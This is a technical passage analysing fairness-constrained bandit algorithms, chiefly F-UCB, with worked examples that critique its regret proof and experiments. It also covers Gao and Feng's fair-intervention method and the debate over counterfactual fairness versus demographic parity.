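Huang and colleagues first built an algorithm without a fairness limit, called D-UCB. It looks for a set W that d-separates the reward from all the user and arm features outside W. Such a set always exists, because the direct causes of the reward qualify, and so do all the user and arm features together. D-UCB uses the set with the fewest combinations of values. Write w for one such combination and z for the values of any intermediate features in it. The estimated reward is

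r̂(x, a) = Σ μ̂(w) · P(z | x, a), summed over z,

where μ̂(w) is the average reward in all earlier rounds with the combination w.

If finishing a video depends only on its length and its relevance to the user, and each has two possible values, the system has four averages to learn. Suppose users have finished 80 per cent of the short videos they found relevant and 30 per cent of the short videos they didn't. If a 40-year-old man has a 0.7 chance of finding a certain short comedy relevant, his estimated reward is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65. The system can use the 80 per cent figure for him even if it comes mostly from women who watched short documentaries.

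D-UCB then applies the upper confidence bound rule, weighting the bounds on the separate averages by the same probabilities. After each round it updates the average for the combination that occurred.

Like other researchers working on causal bandits, Huang and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the probabilities P(z | x, a), so D-UCB does not learn them. In the video example, the designer would have to know how likely each type of user is to find each type of video relevant. A recommender normally has to learn much of this from its users, so part of D-UCB's advantage comes from the information it starts with.

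D-UCB's regret grows like the square root of |W|·T, up to logarithms, where |W| is the number of combinations it has to learn and T is the number of rounds. In the paper's email-advertising example, an advertiser picks a product, a purpose and a sending time for users who differ in gender, age and occupation, which gives 288 combinations of user and arm features. The reward depends directly on the sending time, the email template, the ad's fitness for the user and the length of the subject line, which have 48 combinations. An earlier causal algorithm, C-UCB, learns all 48. D-UCB learns 12, because the length of the subject line depends only on fitness and can be averaged over. Reducing 288 combinations to 12 makes the square root about five times smaller.

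Huang and colleagues also give a general comparison. If N variables are related to the reward, n of them are in W, and each has two values, the regret bound falls from the order of √(2^N·T) to the order of √(2^n·T). With N = 10, n = 3 and 10,000 rounds, it falls from 3,200 to about 280, ignoring constants and logarithms. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because N includes the intermediate features, which an ordinary bandit algorithm can ignore. Algorithms such as LinUCB also avoid learning a separate average for each combination of values, although they need a linear reward to do so.

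### Estimating the reward under another sex

F-UCB adds a limit τ on the counterfactual gap to D-UCB. To estimate the gap, it needs the user's expected reward under each value of the sensitive attribute. It gets these by putting the value in question, s*, into the D-UCB formula wherever the attribute appears:

r̂(s*, a) = Σ μ̂(w with s*) · P(z | s*, the user's other features, a).

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has a 0.6 chance of finding the short comedy relevant, compared with 0.7 for the man. If he were a woman, his expected reward would be 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, so his gap is 0.05. W doesn't contain sex in this example, so the same two averages apply to both sexes, and the gap arises only because a woman would be less likely to find the comedy relevant.

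The formula is correct if the sensitive attribute causes none of the user's other features. Under that condition the counterfactual reward is identifiable, meaning that we can compute it from the graph and the observed data without knowing the structural equations. Huang and colleagues take the condition from a 2019 paper that two of them wrote with Yongkai Wu. Sex doesn't cause age, so the formula is correct in the example above. But sex may well affect income, and we can't learn from data on other people what a particular man would have earned as a woman.

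In that case, Huang and colleagues can only bound the counterfactual reward, which they do by trying every possible value of the affected features. The bounds are more useful for some videos than for others. Suppose sex affects the reward only through income, and the expected rewards are as follows.

| Video | Reward with high income | Reward with low income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 |

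A man with a high income has an expected reward of 0.60 from video A. If he had been a woman, it would be between 0.52 and 0.60, so the gap is at most 0.08 and the video is fair under a threshold of 0.10, whatever his income would have been. For video B, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70. A cautious service would therefore show him A, even if almost everyone with his background would have had a high income regardless of sex. The bounds are most useful when the reward depends little on the features that the sensitive attribute affects.

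Huang and colleagues don't explain how F-UCB should use these bounds. As written, the algorithm computes the gap with the formula for the identifiable case. A designer could apply the fairness test to the largest gap the bounds allow, but the paper doesn't analyse that version.

### How F-UCB chooses

In each round, F-UCB does the following.

1. It estimates the current user's reward and counterfactual gap under every available policy.
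2. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated gap.
3. It keeps only the policies for which the gap plus the allowance is at most τ.
4. From these, it follows the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on the reward.
5. It observes the reward and updates the relevant average.

For each combination w, the allowance for the gap is √(8·log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of earlier rounds with that combination. This is twice the allowance for the reward, because the gap is between two estimated rewards. F-UCB uses deterministic policies, so each policy assigns a given user one video. Suppose τ is 0.10 and the service has three videos.

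| Video | Estimated reward | Upper bound on reward | Estimated gap | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Comedy | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Drama | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

D-UCB would show the comedy. F-UCB rejects it because its true gap might exceed the threshold, even though its estimated gap does not. F-UCB also rejects the drama, which probably has the smallest gap of the three, because few users have seen it and its gap is still uncertain. Uncertainty raises an arm's score in F-UCB, as it does in an ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm, but it can also make the arm ineligible.

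If the allowances are correct, every policy that passes the test is fair, so F-UCB guarantees fairness in each round with high probability. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, however, even a video with an estimated gap of zero passes only after about 2,400 observations of the relevant combination. For all the estimates to hold in every round, δ has to be far smaller than 0.05. For 95 per cent confidence over 5,000 rounds with 12 combinations, the regret theorem's choice of δ raises the requirement to about 12,300 observations, more than twice the number of rounds. Until there are enough observations, the service can show only what is already known to be fair.

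The allowance can be too large or too small, depending on whether W contains the sensitive attribute. If it doesn't, as in the comedy example, errors in the averages mostly cancel when F-UCB subtracts one estimate from the other. The gap in that example is 0.1 times the difference between the two averages. If each average is accurate to within 0.10, the gap is accurate to within 0.02, but the published formula allows for an error of 0.20.

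If W does contain the sensitive attribute, F-UCB needs separate averages for men and women, yet the formula counts only the rounds with the current user's actual sex. Suppose the service has shown a video to 400 men and 25 women who are otherwise alike. With δ = 0.05, the two averages have allowances of 0.12 and 0.49, which add up to 0.61, but the published formula gives 0.24 for a man. F-UCB could therefore approve a video for him although the service has very little data on how he would fare as a woman. The appendix has the same problem, since it uses a single count to limit the error in the gap. The paper's experiments don't test this case, because neither of their two graphs includes sex in W.

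### The regret theorem and its benchmark

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ_E,

Regret(T) ≤ (2/(τ − Δ₀) + 1) · ( 2√(2·|W|·T·log(1/δ_E)) + 4√(T·log(2/δ_E)·log(1/δ_E)) ).

Huang and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists, and Δ₀ is its largest gap over all rounds. For a threshold of 0.10, the first factor of the bound is 21 if Δ₀ is 0, 41 if it is 0.05, and 201 if it is 0.09. The rest of the bound grows like √(|W|·T), as for D-UCB.

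The benchmark is the best policy overall, fair or not, and Huang and colleagues kept it in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022. But the theorem can't be true with this benchmark. Suppose the best video for every user has an expected reward of 0.60 and a gap of 0.20, while the best fair video has an expected reward of 0.55. An algorithm that is fair in every round then loses at least 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. A loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, eventually exceeds any multiple of √T.

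The mistake comes from a proof that Huang and colleagues adapted from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, each arm has an unknown average reward and an unknown average cost, and the policy's expected cost must be at most τ in every round. Huang and colleagues treat the counterfactual gap as the cost. But Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that meets the limit.

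Their algorithm uses a high estimate of each arm's reward and a high estimate of its cost. In early rounds, the best permitted policy may therefore fail the cost test, because the algorithm doesn't yet have enough data to approve it. To deal with this, the proof considers a mixture that follows the best policy with probability γ and otherwise plays a known safe arm. The largest γ that passes the test is

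γ = (τ − c₀) / (c̃ − c₀),

where c₀ is the cost of the safe arm and c̃ is the high estimate of the best policy's cost. If τ is 0.10, c₀ is 0 and c̃ is 0.16, the mixture can follow the best policy 62.5 per cent of the time. As data accumulate, c̃ falls towards the true cost. If the true cost is at most 0.10, γ rises to 1 and the mixture becomes the best policy. If the true cost is 0.20, γ can never exceed 0.5 while the estimates hold, and the loss never goes away.

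At this step, Pacchiano and colleagues state that they rely on the best policy being within the limit. The appendix on F-UCB contains nearly the same inequality but doesn't mention this condition, which does not hold when the benchmark policy is unfair. So the argument can at most bound regret against the best fair policy, the benchmark Huh and colleagues later adopted.

Even with that correction, the proof doesn't apply to F-UCB as described. The argument compares the algorithm's choice with the mixture, so the algorithm must be able to choose the mixture. F-UCB can't, because it chooses only among deterministic policies. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm chooses probabilities over arms, and they show that it never needs to mix more than two arms when there is one limit.

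For example, a service might have two videos, both with a gap of zero. The first has an expected reward of 0.5, and the service knows in advance that it is fair. The second has an expected reward of 0.9, but nobody has seen it, and it shares no combinations in W with the first. The allowance for the second video's gap is far above τ, so F-UCB rejects it. Since F-UCB never shows it, the allowance never shrinks. The service loses 0.4 in every round compared with the best fair policy, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If the two videos did share their combinations, showing the first would also provide data about the second, and F-UCB could eventually approve it.

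Randomising would solve the problem but weaken the guarantee to the user. If a gap can't exceed 1, the service can show the unknown video with probability 0.1 and the safe one otherwise, and the expected gap will be at most 0.10 whatever the unknown video's true gap is. But under a limit on the policy's expected gap, a service could also choose by coin toss between a video with a gap of +0.3 and one with a gap of −0.3. The policy would count as perfectly fair, even though each user would see a video with a gap of 0.3 in one direction or the other. Pacchiano and colleagues make the same distinction for costs and note that limiting the policy's expected cost, rather than the cost of each arm played, allows higher rewards.

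The two problems also differ in what the algorithm observes. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm observes a cost each time it plays an arm, so each play improves its estimate of that arm's cost. F-UCB never observes a gap. For example, if W contains sex, showing a video to more men doesn't reveal how women would respond to it.

The theorem also assumes much more exploration than the published algorithm carries out. To make up for the part of the mixture that plays the safe arm, the proof multiplies the allowance for the reward by 2/(τ − Δ₀), a factor that F-UCB's instructions don't include. This factor is 20 when the threshold τ is 0.10 and the safe policy has no gap (Δ₀ = 0).

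The bound is also too loose to be informative in runs of ordinary length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can't exceed T. With 12 combinations, a threshold of 0.10, a safe policy with no gap and 95 per cent confidence, the printed bound stays above T until about 400,000 rounds. The printed formula also has log(1/δ_E) where the proof, like Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem, has a larger logarithm that grows with T. With the larger logarithm, the bound stays above T until about 2.9 million rounds.

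Some of this loss is probably unavoidable. For K arms, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K·T) or 1/(τ − c₀)², whichever is larger. If the safe arm's cost is 0.01 below the limit, the second term is 10,000, compared with 100 for a margin of 0.10. When the safe arm's cost is close to the limit, an algorithm that must stay within the limit while it learns can try unknown arms only rarely.

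### Finding the best fair algorithm to deploy

Gao and Feng (2021), in *Identifying Best Fair Intervention*, also combined bandits with counterfactual fairness, but for a one-time choice. An advertising marketplace with a limited testing budget wants to deploy the click-prediction algorithm that earns the most revenue among those that meet a fairness limit. The aim is to minimise the probability of picking the wrong algorithm, so the method isn't penalised for treating users unfairly during the test.

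Their fairness limit applies to averages. It compares the average revenue for all men with what it would be if the same men were women, and does the reverse for women. An algorithm is fair if both differences are below a chosen threshold. If the difference were +0.2 for half the men and −0.2 for the other half, the average would be zero and the algorithm would pass, but F-UCB with a threshold of 0.10 would reject it for every man.

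Under Gao and Feng's assumptions, the limit is equivalent to a group criterion. They assume that nothing in the model causes sex, so men and women have the same distribution of noise. On average, men who became women would therefore do as well as actual women. In the earlier example with technology channels, the underlying interest U averages 5 for both sexes. Men have an average expected reward of 0.6 and women 0.5, and the men's average would be 0.5 if they were women. Gao and Feng's measure therefore gives the same number as a direct comparison of men's and women's averages. It also gives the same number as a simple intervention on sex, although they present the two as different.

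The causal model still reduces the amount of data needed. Gao and Feng use importance sampling, which reweights results from one algorithm to estimate how another would perform. If the current algorithm gives a particular prediction for a type of user 20 per cent of the time and a new one would do so 60 per cent of the time, each such result counts three times towards the estimate for the new one. They apply the same method to sex. If 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women make a certain search, they give a woman's result after that search a weight of three when estimating how women would fare as men. To keep a few huge weights from dominating the estimate, they discard results with weights above a cutoff, which introduces a small bias.

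This requires knowing how each candidate algorithm responds to its inputs, and how sex affects the variables it influences directly. The rest of the causal graph can remain unknown. The marketplace may also recruit volunteers of one sex, at a cost, if it needs more data about that group.

Their method, constraint successive rejection, proceeds in phases. In phase l, it drops every algorithm whose estimated gap exceeds the limit by more than 3/2^l. It also drops any whose estimated revenue is more than 5/2^l below that of the best algorithm it has already confirmed as fair. By phase six, these margins are about 0.05 and 0.08. Gao and Feng prove that the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of samples, up to a logarithmic factor. If no candidate is fair, the probability that the method reports this approaches 1. Both rates depend on how close the candidates are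 to the limit and to each other.

They compared two versions of the method with a simpler approach that uses half the budget to find the fair algorithms and the other half to find the best of those. In simulations with 30 candidate algorithms, the version that reused samples from earlier phases made the fewest errors whenever the fairness limit ruled some candidates out. With a limit of 0.03, which only nine candidates met, all the methods often chose wrongly, but this version improved clearly as the budget grew. When every candidate easily met the limit, the simpler approach did well, and the samples the new method used to check fairness were wasted.

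Gao and Feng also tested the method on HEPAR-II, a 70-variable model of liver disease. The candidate algorithms were ten made-up distributions for one variable, fibrosis, and the reward was cancer. The method needed to observe only six of the 70 variables. With budgets of 2,000 to 10,000 samples, both versions made fewer errors than the simpler approach.

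## Counting unfair recommendations during exploration (2021–2022)

Huang and colleagues tested F-UCB in two simulations, one with marketing emails and one with videos, and counted how many of 5,000 recommendations were unfair. F-UCB made no unfair recommendations at any of the five thresholds tested, while one of the other algorithms made 3,473. These counts are their main experimental evidence that a system can stay within a counterfactual fairness limit in every round while it learns. But the counts are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, because under the strictest threshold its fairness test would have rejected every possible recommendation from the second round to the last.

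### The email experiment

The first simulation uses the email-advertising example described above. The reward represents a click, and Huang and colleagues set it to

R = (template + fitness + subject length + sending time) / 12 + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Gender, the sensitive attribute, isn't in this formula. It can affect the reward only by changing one of the intermediate features, such as how well the ad fits the user. The algorithms had to learn the rewards and started with no observations.

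The table gives averages over five runs of 5,000 rounds. UCB is the ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm, which does not use the causal graph.

| Threshold τ | Unfair: UCB | Unfair: C-UCB | Unfair: D-UCB | Unfair: F-UCB | Regret of F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,030 | 3,176 | 3,473 | 0 | 392 |
| 0.2 | 1,383 | 1,487 | 1,818 | 0 | 364 |
| 0.3 | 482 | 594 | 739 | 0 | 355 |
| 0.4 | 141 | 185 | 234 | 0 | 318 |
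| 0.5 | 18 | 27 | 47 | 0 | 314 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised F-UCB's regret by a quarter, from about 0.063 per round to 0.078. Regret is measured against the best policy overall, so these figures include any reward F-UCB lost by avoiding unfair emails.

Huang and colleagues call an unfair decision a fairness violation but don't explain how they identified one. Presumably they counted a round if the absolute counterfactual gap of the chosen email exceeded τ for that user. They don't say whether they used the true gap or each algorithm's estimate of it. They could have computed the true gap, since the experimenter in a simulation knows all the probabilities and the reward formula. If they used F-UCB's own estimates, we learn very little from the zeros, because F-UCB is designed to send only emails whose estimated gap is below τ.

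### Why the best learner was the most unfair

Huang and colleagues plotted the regret of all four algorithms, with τ = 0.3 for F-UCB. D-UCB ended with the lowest regret, followed by F-UCB, C-UCB and UCB. D-UCB also made unfair decisions most often. Among the three algorithms without a fairness limit, it was followed by C-UCB and then UCB at every threshold.

The paper doesn't discuss this, but we would expect it if the emails with the highest rewards also tend to have large gaps. Suppose a service has two emails, and the better one has a gap of 0.2 and the other has none. With a threshold of 0.1, a service that picks at random is unfair half the time, while one that has learned to pick the better email is unfair every time.

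UCB probably chose emails almost at random. It keeps a separate average reward for each of the 288 combinations of user and email features, so 5,000 rounds give it about 17 observations of each if they are evenly spread. The experiment set δ, the accepted chance of error, to 1/t² in round t. With 17 observations, the allowance for uncertainty is then still about 1.4 at the end of the run, which is larger than any likely difference in rewards. UCB would therefore mostly have sent the emails it had tried least, and its 61 per cent rate of unfairness may be close to the rate for emails chosen at random. D-UCB has only 12 averages to learn, with about 417 observations of each and an allowance of 0.29, so it could begin to favour the best emails. It was unfair in 69 per cent of rounds.

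These three algorithms ignore τ, so their counts at the five thresholds also show how large the gaps were. UCB had 1,647 rounds with a gap between 0.1 and 0.2, and D-UCB had 1,655. Above 0.2, UCB had 1,383 rounds and D-UCB had 1,818. Nearly all of the additional unfair rounds that came with D-UCB's better learning therefore had gaps above 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, D-UCB was unfair more than twice as often as UCB.

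If this explanation is right, users who arrived after D-UCB had learned which emails worked best would have been more likely to get an unfair email than users who arrived at the start. Most of the unfairness in the email experiment would then not have been a temporary effect of exploration. The paper reports only totals for whole runs, which aren't enough to confirm this.

The number of unfair rounds is easy to understand, and it suits a per-round guarantee, which a single violation breaks. But it gives a gap of 0.11 the same weight as a gap of 0.60, which is one reason later papers add up the sizes of violations instead. It also doesn't show the direction of the gap. If men get more out of an email than they would as women, the round counts as unfair both for a man who gains and for a woman who loses. The 3,473 unfair decisions may therefore include many users who did better because of their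 gender, and the paper doesn't separate them from those who did worse.

### The video experiment

The second simulation compares F-UCB with Fair-LinUCB, the 2020 algorithm that tries to equalise the average rewards of men and women. Huang and colleagues again combined census records from the Adult dataset with data on YouTube videos. They selected 10,000 instances, used half of them to construct the causal graph, and drew the users and videos for the 5,000 rounds from the other half. The user features are age, sex, race and income, and the video features are length, rating, views and comments. Sex is the sensitive attribute, and the reward is

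R = (age + income + rating + views) / 5 + noise,

with the same amount of noise as before.

| Threshold τ | Unfair: Fair-LinUCB | Unfair: F-UCB | Regret of F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,053 | 0 | 361 |
| 0.2 | 1,221 | 0 | 332 |
| 0.3 | 602 | 0 | 323 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 0 | 303 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 296 |

With a threshold of 0.1, Fair-LinUCB was unfair to 41 per cent of users, but its regret, about 250, was lower than F-UCB's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the linear reward formula, which suits Fair-LinUCB. The table supports this explanation. F-UCB's regret was about 46 higher even at a threshold of 0.5, where the fairness limit hardly matters because Fair-LinUCB exceeded it only six times. Tightening the limit to 0.1 added another 65.

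The counts of unfair decisions are harder to explain. The reward is a sum, so a user's age and income add the same amount whichever video the service shows. Sex isn't in the formula and doesn't cause age, so it could affect the reward from a given video only through income. If we hold income at its observed value, as F-UCB's main formula does, every video has a gap of zero. If we let income change with sex, the gap may be large, but it is the same for every video. Either way, the choice of video doesn't affect whether the round is fair, so two algorithms that served the same users should have had the same number of unfair decisions. But the paper reports 2,053 for one and 0 for the other.

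One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues let the recommendation change with the user's sex, comparing the reward from the video the algorithm shows a man with the reward from the video it would have shown him as a woman. F-UCB's reward estimates in this experiment depend on age, income, rating and views, but not on sex, so with income held fixed it would pick the same video in both cases. It would therefore be perfectly fair from the first round, before learning anything. Fair-LinUCB can pick different videos. The paper's definition of the counterfactual reward allows this interpretation, although its formula for estimating the gap keeps the video the same. If this is what happened, F-UCB's zeros in the video experiment come from ignoring sex and don't show whether its fairness test works.

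### Approving recommendations before there are data

F-UCB is supposed to make a recommendation only if the estimated gap plus an allowance for uncertainty is at most τ. With δ = 1/t², the allowance in round t for a combination of features that has occurred N times is

√(8·log(t²) / N) = √(16·log t / N).

No recommendation could have passed. In the last round, t is 5,000, so even if every earlier round had involved the same combination, N would be about 5,000 and the allowance about 0.165. That is above the threshold of 0.1 before we add the estimated gap, and the allowance is larger in every earlier round except the first.

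The next table shows the first round in which a recommendation with an estimated gap of zero could pass, according to the published formula. In the last column, the observations are spread evenly over the 12 combinations that F-UCB has to learn in the email experiment.

| Threshold τ | All observations in one combination | Spread over 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15,430 | 237,700 |
| 0.2 | 3,230 | 52,100 |
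| 0.3 | 1,270 | 21,300 |
| 0.4 | 650 | 11,200 |
| 0.5 | 380 | 6,800 |

With an even spread, no policy would have passed within 5,000 rounds, even at a threshold of 0.5. Huang and colleagues don't say what F-UCB does when no policy passes, but they report that with τ = 0.3 it had lower regret than D-UCB for the first 2,000 rounds. They suggest that many of the fair policies may have had high rewards, so F-UCB did well early on by choosing among them. For that to happen, F-UCB must have approved policies long before any could have passed under the published formula.

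The first round has the opposite problem, because every email passes. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the allowance is zero, and with no data there is no estimated gap. The choice among the emails is therefore arbitrary. If about 60 per cent of the possible emails are unfair at τ = 0.1, at least one of the five runs probably started with a violation.

Huang and colleagues may have used a smaller allowance. The published formula gives one large enough for noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the noise in the simulations had a standard deviation of 0.1. Knowing this would justify an allowance about ten times smaller, with a little added in the email experiment because subject-line length also varies. At a threshold of 0.1, an email with an estimated gap of zero would then need about 136 observations at the end of the run, compared with 13,600 under the published formula. But it still couldn't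 pass before about round 67, or about round 1,390 if the observations were spread over 12 combinations. A smaller allowance could therefore explain the later rounds, but Huang and colleagues would still have needed another rule for the first users.

The published paper describes no such rule or smaller allowance for the experiments. It states that every algorithm in the email experiment began without previous observations, which rules out a head start. In the theory, the allowance for the gap has a scale factor of 1, which the paper describes as the lowest value the proof permits.

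The designer could, however, have approved some emails without any data about rewards. For the short comedy in the earlier example, the known chances that a man or a woman finds it relevant make the gap 0.1 times the difference between two average rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so the gap is at most 0.1 and the comedy is fair under a threshold of 0.1 before anybody has watched it. F-UCB's published test doesn't use this reasoning and would reject the comedy until it had thousands of observations.

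For other recommendations, the published allowance can be too small. F-UCB weights the uncertainty about each combination by the user's actual chance of being in it, but a man might have had a very different chance had he been a woman. Suppose an ad has a 0.9 chance of being a good fit for a man and a 0.1 chance for a woman. The service has 900 observations of the reward when the fit is good and 25 when it is bad. With δ = 0.05, the first average could be off by 0.08 and the second by 0.49. The gap is 0.8 times the difference between the averages, so it could be off by as much as 0.46. The published allowance for a man is only 0.24, because it gives the poorly known average a weight of 0.1. This can happen even when F-UCB doesn't use sex to predict the reward, so it could affect the email experiment.

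### Knowing that a safe policy exists

In 2025, Chen and colleagues raised a more general form of this problem. F-UCB's theory assumes that a safe policy exists, meaning one whose gap stays within the threshold in every round, but the algorithm isn't given this policy and doesn't use it when approving others. Chen and colleagues therefore found it unclear what guarantees that the list of approved policies isn't empty in the early rounds. They point out that Pacchiano and colleagues, whose proof F-UCB borrows, assume that the algorithm is given a safe policy in advance, and regard this as absolutely necessary for their problem.

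The weaker assumption is needed because without a safe policy, no algorithm could be fair in every round, however much it knew, and the regret bound, which depends on the safe policy's gap, would be meaningless. But the assumption can fail. In the 2020 simulation of educational videos, a student's reward was 0.3 higher if the speaker had the same gender, so changing only a student's gender changes the reward by 0.3 for every student and every video. F-UCB shows each type of user a single video, so it would have no safe policy at any threshold below 0.3.

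An algorithm that is given a safe policy can follow it until it has enough data to approve another. Chen and colleagues accept that requiring a known safe policy may be reasonable in some settings, but doubt that it is in this one. The gap depends on the same unknown rewards that the system is trying to learn, so it isn't obvious how anyone could identify a fair choice beforehand. There are two exceptions. For recommendations like the comedy, the known probabilities already limit the gap. The gap is also zero for everyone if the service sends no email, because nobody can click on one, but the service would then learn little about which emails are fair.

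Chen and colleagues allow some violations and limit their total. Huh and colleagues also allow violations. In the experiments, their two algorithms began with 100 rounds of random choices and used a confidence-interval coefficient of 0.01 instead of the 11 in their theory. Any algorithm in the comparison that had no arm left that might be fair picked one at random. Their own algorithms keep every arm that the data haven't shown to be unfair, so they have many arms to choose from when data are scarce, while F-UCB has few or none. With either approach, more data help only if the observed rewards carry information about the counterfactual ones, a condition known as coverage.

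Neither group tested F-UCB. Chen and colleagues considered it for comparison despite its being designed for a different causal graph, but its code was not available at the time.

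## Why per-round guarantees and group criteria differ (2022–2024)

A recommendation service can give men and women equal rewards on average while every user has a large counterfactual gap, and it can keep every gap at zero while men do much better than women on average. Fair-LinUCB aims only for equal averages, and Huang and colleagues counted 2,053 of its decisions as unfair to individuals. Yet in 2022 two researchers argued that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, the group criterion that requires equal rates of each decision. Their argument is partly correct, but it assumes that the sensitive attribute shares no causes with people's other features, and it doesn't cover the limit on expected rewards that F-UCB uses.

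### Equal averages with unequal individuals, and the reverse

Suppose every user has one of two profiles, P or Q, and that a film service and a music service produce these expected rewards.

| Service | Profile | Men's reward | Women's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | P | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Film | Q | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Music | P | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Music | Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

On the film service, the two profiles are equally common among men and among women. Both sexes therefore average 0.6, and the service meets the group criterion exactly. But if changing a user's sex leaves the profile unchanged, every user has a gap of 0.3 in one direction or the other, so every round violates a fairness threshold of 0.10.

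On the music service, 75 per cent of men have profile P, but only 25 per cent of women do. Men's average reward is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and women's is 0.5. If we hold the profile fixed, no user has a gap, so there are no violations at any threshold. As long as the gaps stay at zero, the averages differ by half the difference between the two profiles' rewards, so the service could equalise the averages only by giving both profiles the same reward.

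A formula covers both cases. Let m(x) and w(x) be the expected rewards of men and women with profile x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of men and of women who have that profile. Then

men's average − women's average = Σ p(x)·[ m(x) − w(x) ] + Σ [ p(x) − q(x) ]·w(x), summed over profiles x.

The first sum averages the individual gaps, and the second reflects the different mix of profiles. For the film service, both sums are zero, with gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 canceling in the first. For the music service, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.2. A per-round guarantee limits every gap in the first sum but does not limit the second sum, while a group criterion limits only the total of the two sums.

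Effects can also cancel between the two sums. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a company that hires accountants by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones. But for historical reasons women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. Men and women end up with the same distribution of scores and the same hiring rate. Sex still has an indirect effect of about 14 percentage points through the test, but an equal and opposite association between sex and age cancels it. Plecko and Bareinboim consider this potentially acceptable if women leave by choice but not if something drives them out, although the hiring rates are the same in both cases.

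### If sex affects the profile

The music service has no gaps only because we held the profile fixed. Gaps appear if sex causes the profile and we recompute it.

Suppose a noise term U is uniform between 0 and 1. A man has profile P if his U is below 0.75, and a woman has it if hers is below 0.25. A man with profile P would have a one-in-three chance of keeping it if he were a woman. His expected reward would be 0.53 instead of 0.80, a gap of 0.27. A man with profile Q would still have profile Q, so his gap is zero.

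As with the technology channels, the same data also fit a different rule, in which women have profile P if U is above 0.75. Under that rule, changing any user's sex would change their profile. Men with profile P would have a gap of +0.4, and men with profile Q a gap of −0.4.

The average gap among men is 0.2 under both rules, which is also the difference between men's and women's averages. These two quantities are always equal when sex shares no causes with the other variables, as in Gao and Feng's model. We can therefore learn the average gap from the data, but not how it is divided among individuals. The equality also means that if every recomputed gap under a policy is at most 0.10, men's and women's averages under that policy can't differ by more than 0.10. But the averages can be close even when individual gaps are large, because the gaps can cancel.

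The music service's mix of profiles might instead have come from advertising to men in technology magazines and to women elsewhere, which attracted different kinds of men and women. A user's profile would then stay the same if we changed their sex, so the gaps would be zero even after recomputing.

### Averages over many rounds

In a learning system the policy changes over time, so a group criterion can let later rounds make up for earlier ones. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women take turns using a service. For the first 1,000 rounds, while the service is still learning, every user would get 0.2 more as a man than as a woman. After that, every user would get about 0.022 more as a woman. The 500 early women lose a total of 100 and the 4,500 later women gain a total of about 100, so the two groups' averages over all rounds are equal.

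But the gains go to different women from those who lost. With a threshold of 0.10, each of the first 1,000 rounds is a violation, regardless of what happens later. A per-round guarantee would have ruled out those recommendations when the users arrived.

Timing can also produce unequal averages without any violations. Suppose a service always treats men and women identically, and its average reward rises from 0.5 in the first half of the run to 0.7 in the second. If all the women arrive in the first half and all the men in the second, women average 0.5 and men 0.7, even though no user would have done better as the other sex in the same round. Turning a per-round limit into a limit on averages over the whole run therefore also requires men and women to arrive in steady proportions.

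Neither requirement protects early users from bad recommendations. If the first 1,000 users get 0.3 and everyone else gets 0.7, regardless of sex, there are no counterfactual gaps and the averages for men and women can be equal. A per-round counterfactual guarantee covers each arrival, but it limits only differences due to the sensitive attribute, not how much worse off someone is for arriving early.

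### The argument that the criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair decision rule satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any rule with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper that defined counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither criterion implies the other in general.

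They agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal models. Suppose a decision Ŷ satisfies the condition of Kusner and colleagues, and the sensitive attribute S shares no causes with the other variables. Then, for any two values s and s′ of the attribute,

P( Ŷ = y | S = s ) = P( Ŷ(S←s′) = y | S = s )

= P( Ŷ(S←s′) = y | S = s′ )

= P( Ŷ = y | S = s′ ).

Let s be male and s′ female. The first line averages the fairness condition over men's features. If each man would have the same chance of each decision had he been a woman, the same is true of men as a whole. The second line holds because men and women have the same distribution of noise, so men would get the same mix of decisions as actual women if their sex were changed to female. The third line holds because setting a woman's sex to female changes nothing. Men and women therefore get each decision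 at the same rate.

Kusner and colleagues had already included a version of this connection in an appendix, for cases where a person's features and sensitive attribute determine the relevant noise exactly. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, also proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity a few months before Rosenblatt and Witter did.

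*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for graduate admissions at Berkeley and points out that a valid test of demographic parity is therefore also a test of counterfactual fairness. If men and women have different admission rates, and sex shares no causes with the choice of course, admissions fail the basic 2017 definition. They fail it even if no department considers an applicant's sex, as long as women apply to more competitive courses. Such admissions can satisfy the path-dependent definition, but Silva notes that path-dependent versions have no simple connection to demographic parity. The same reasoning applies to the music service, where profiles take the place of courses.

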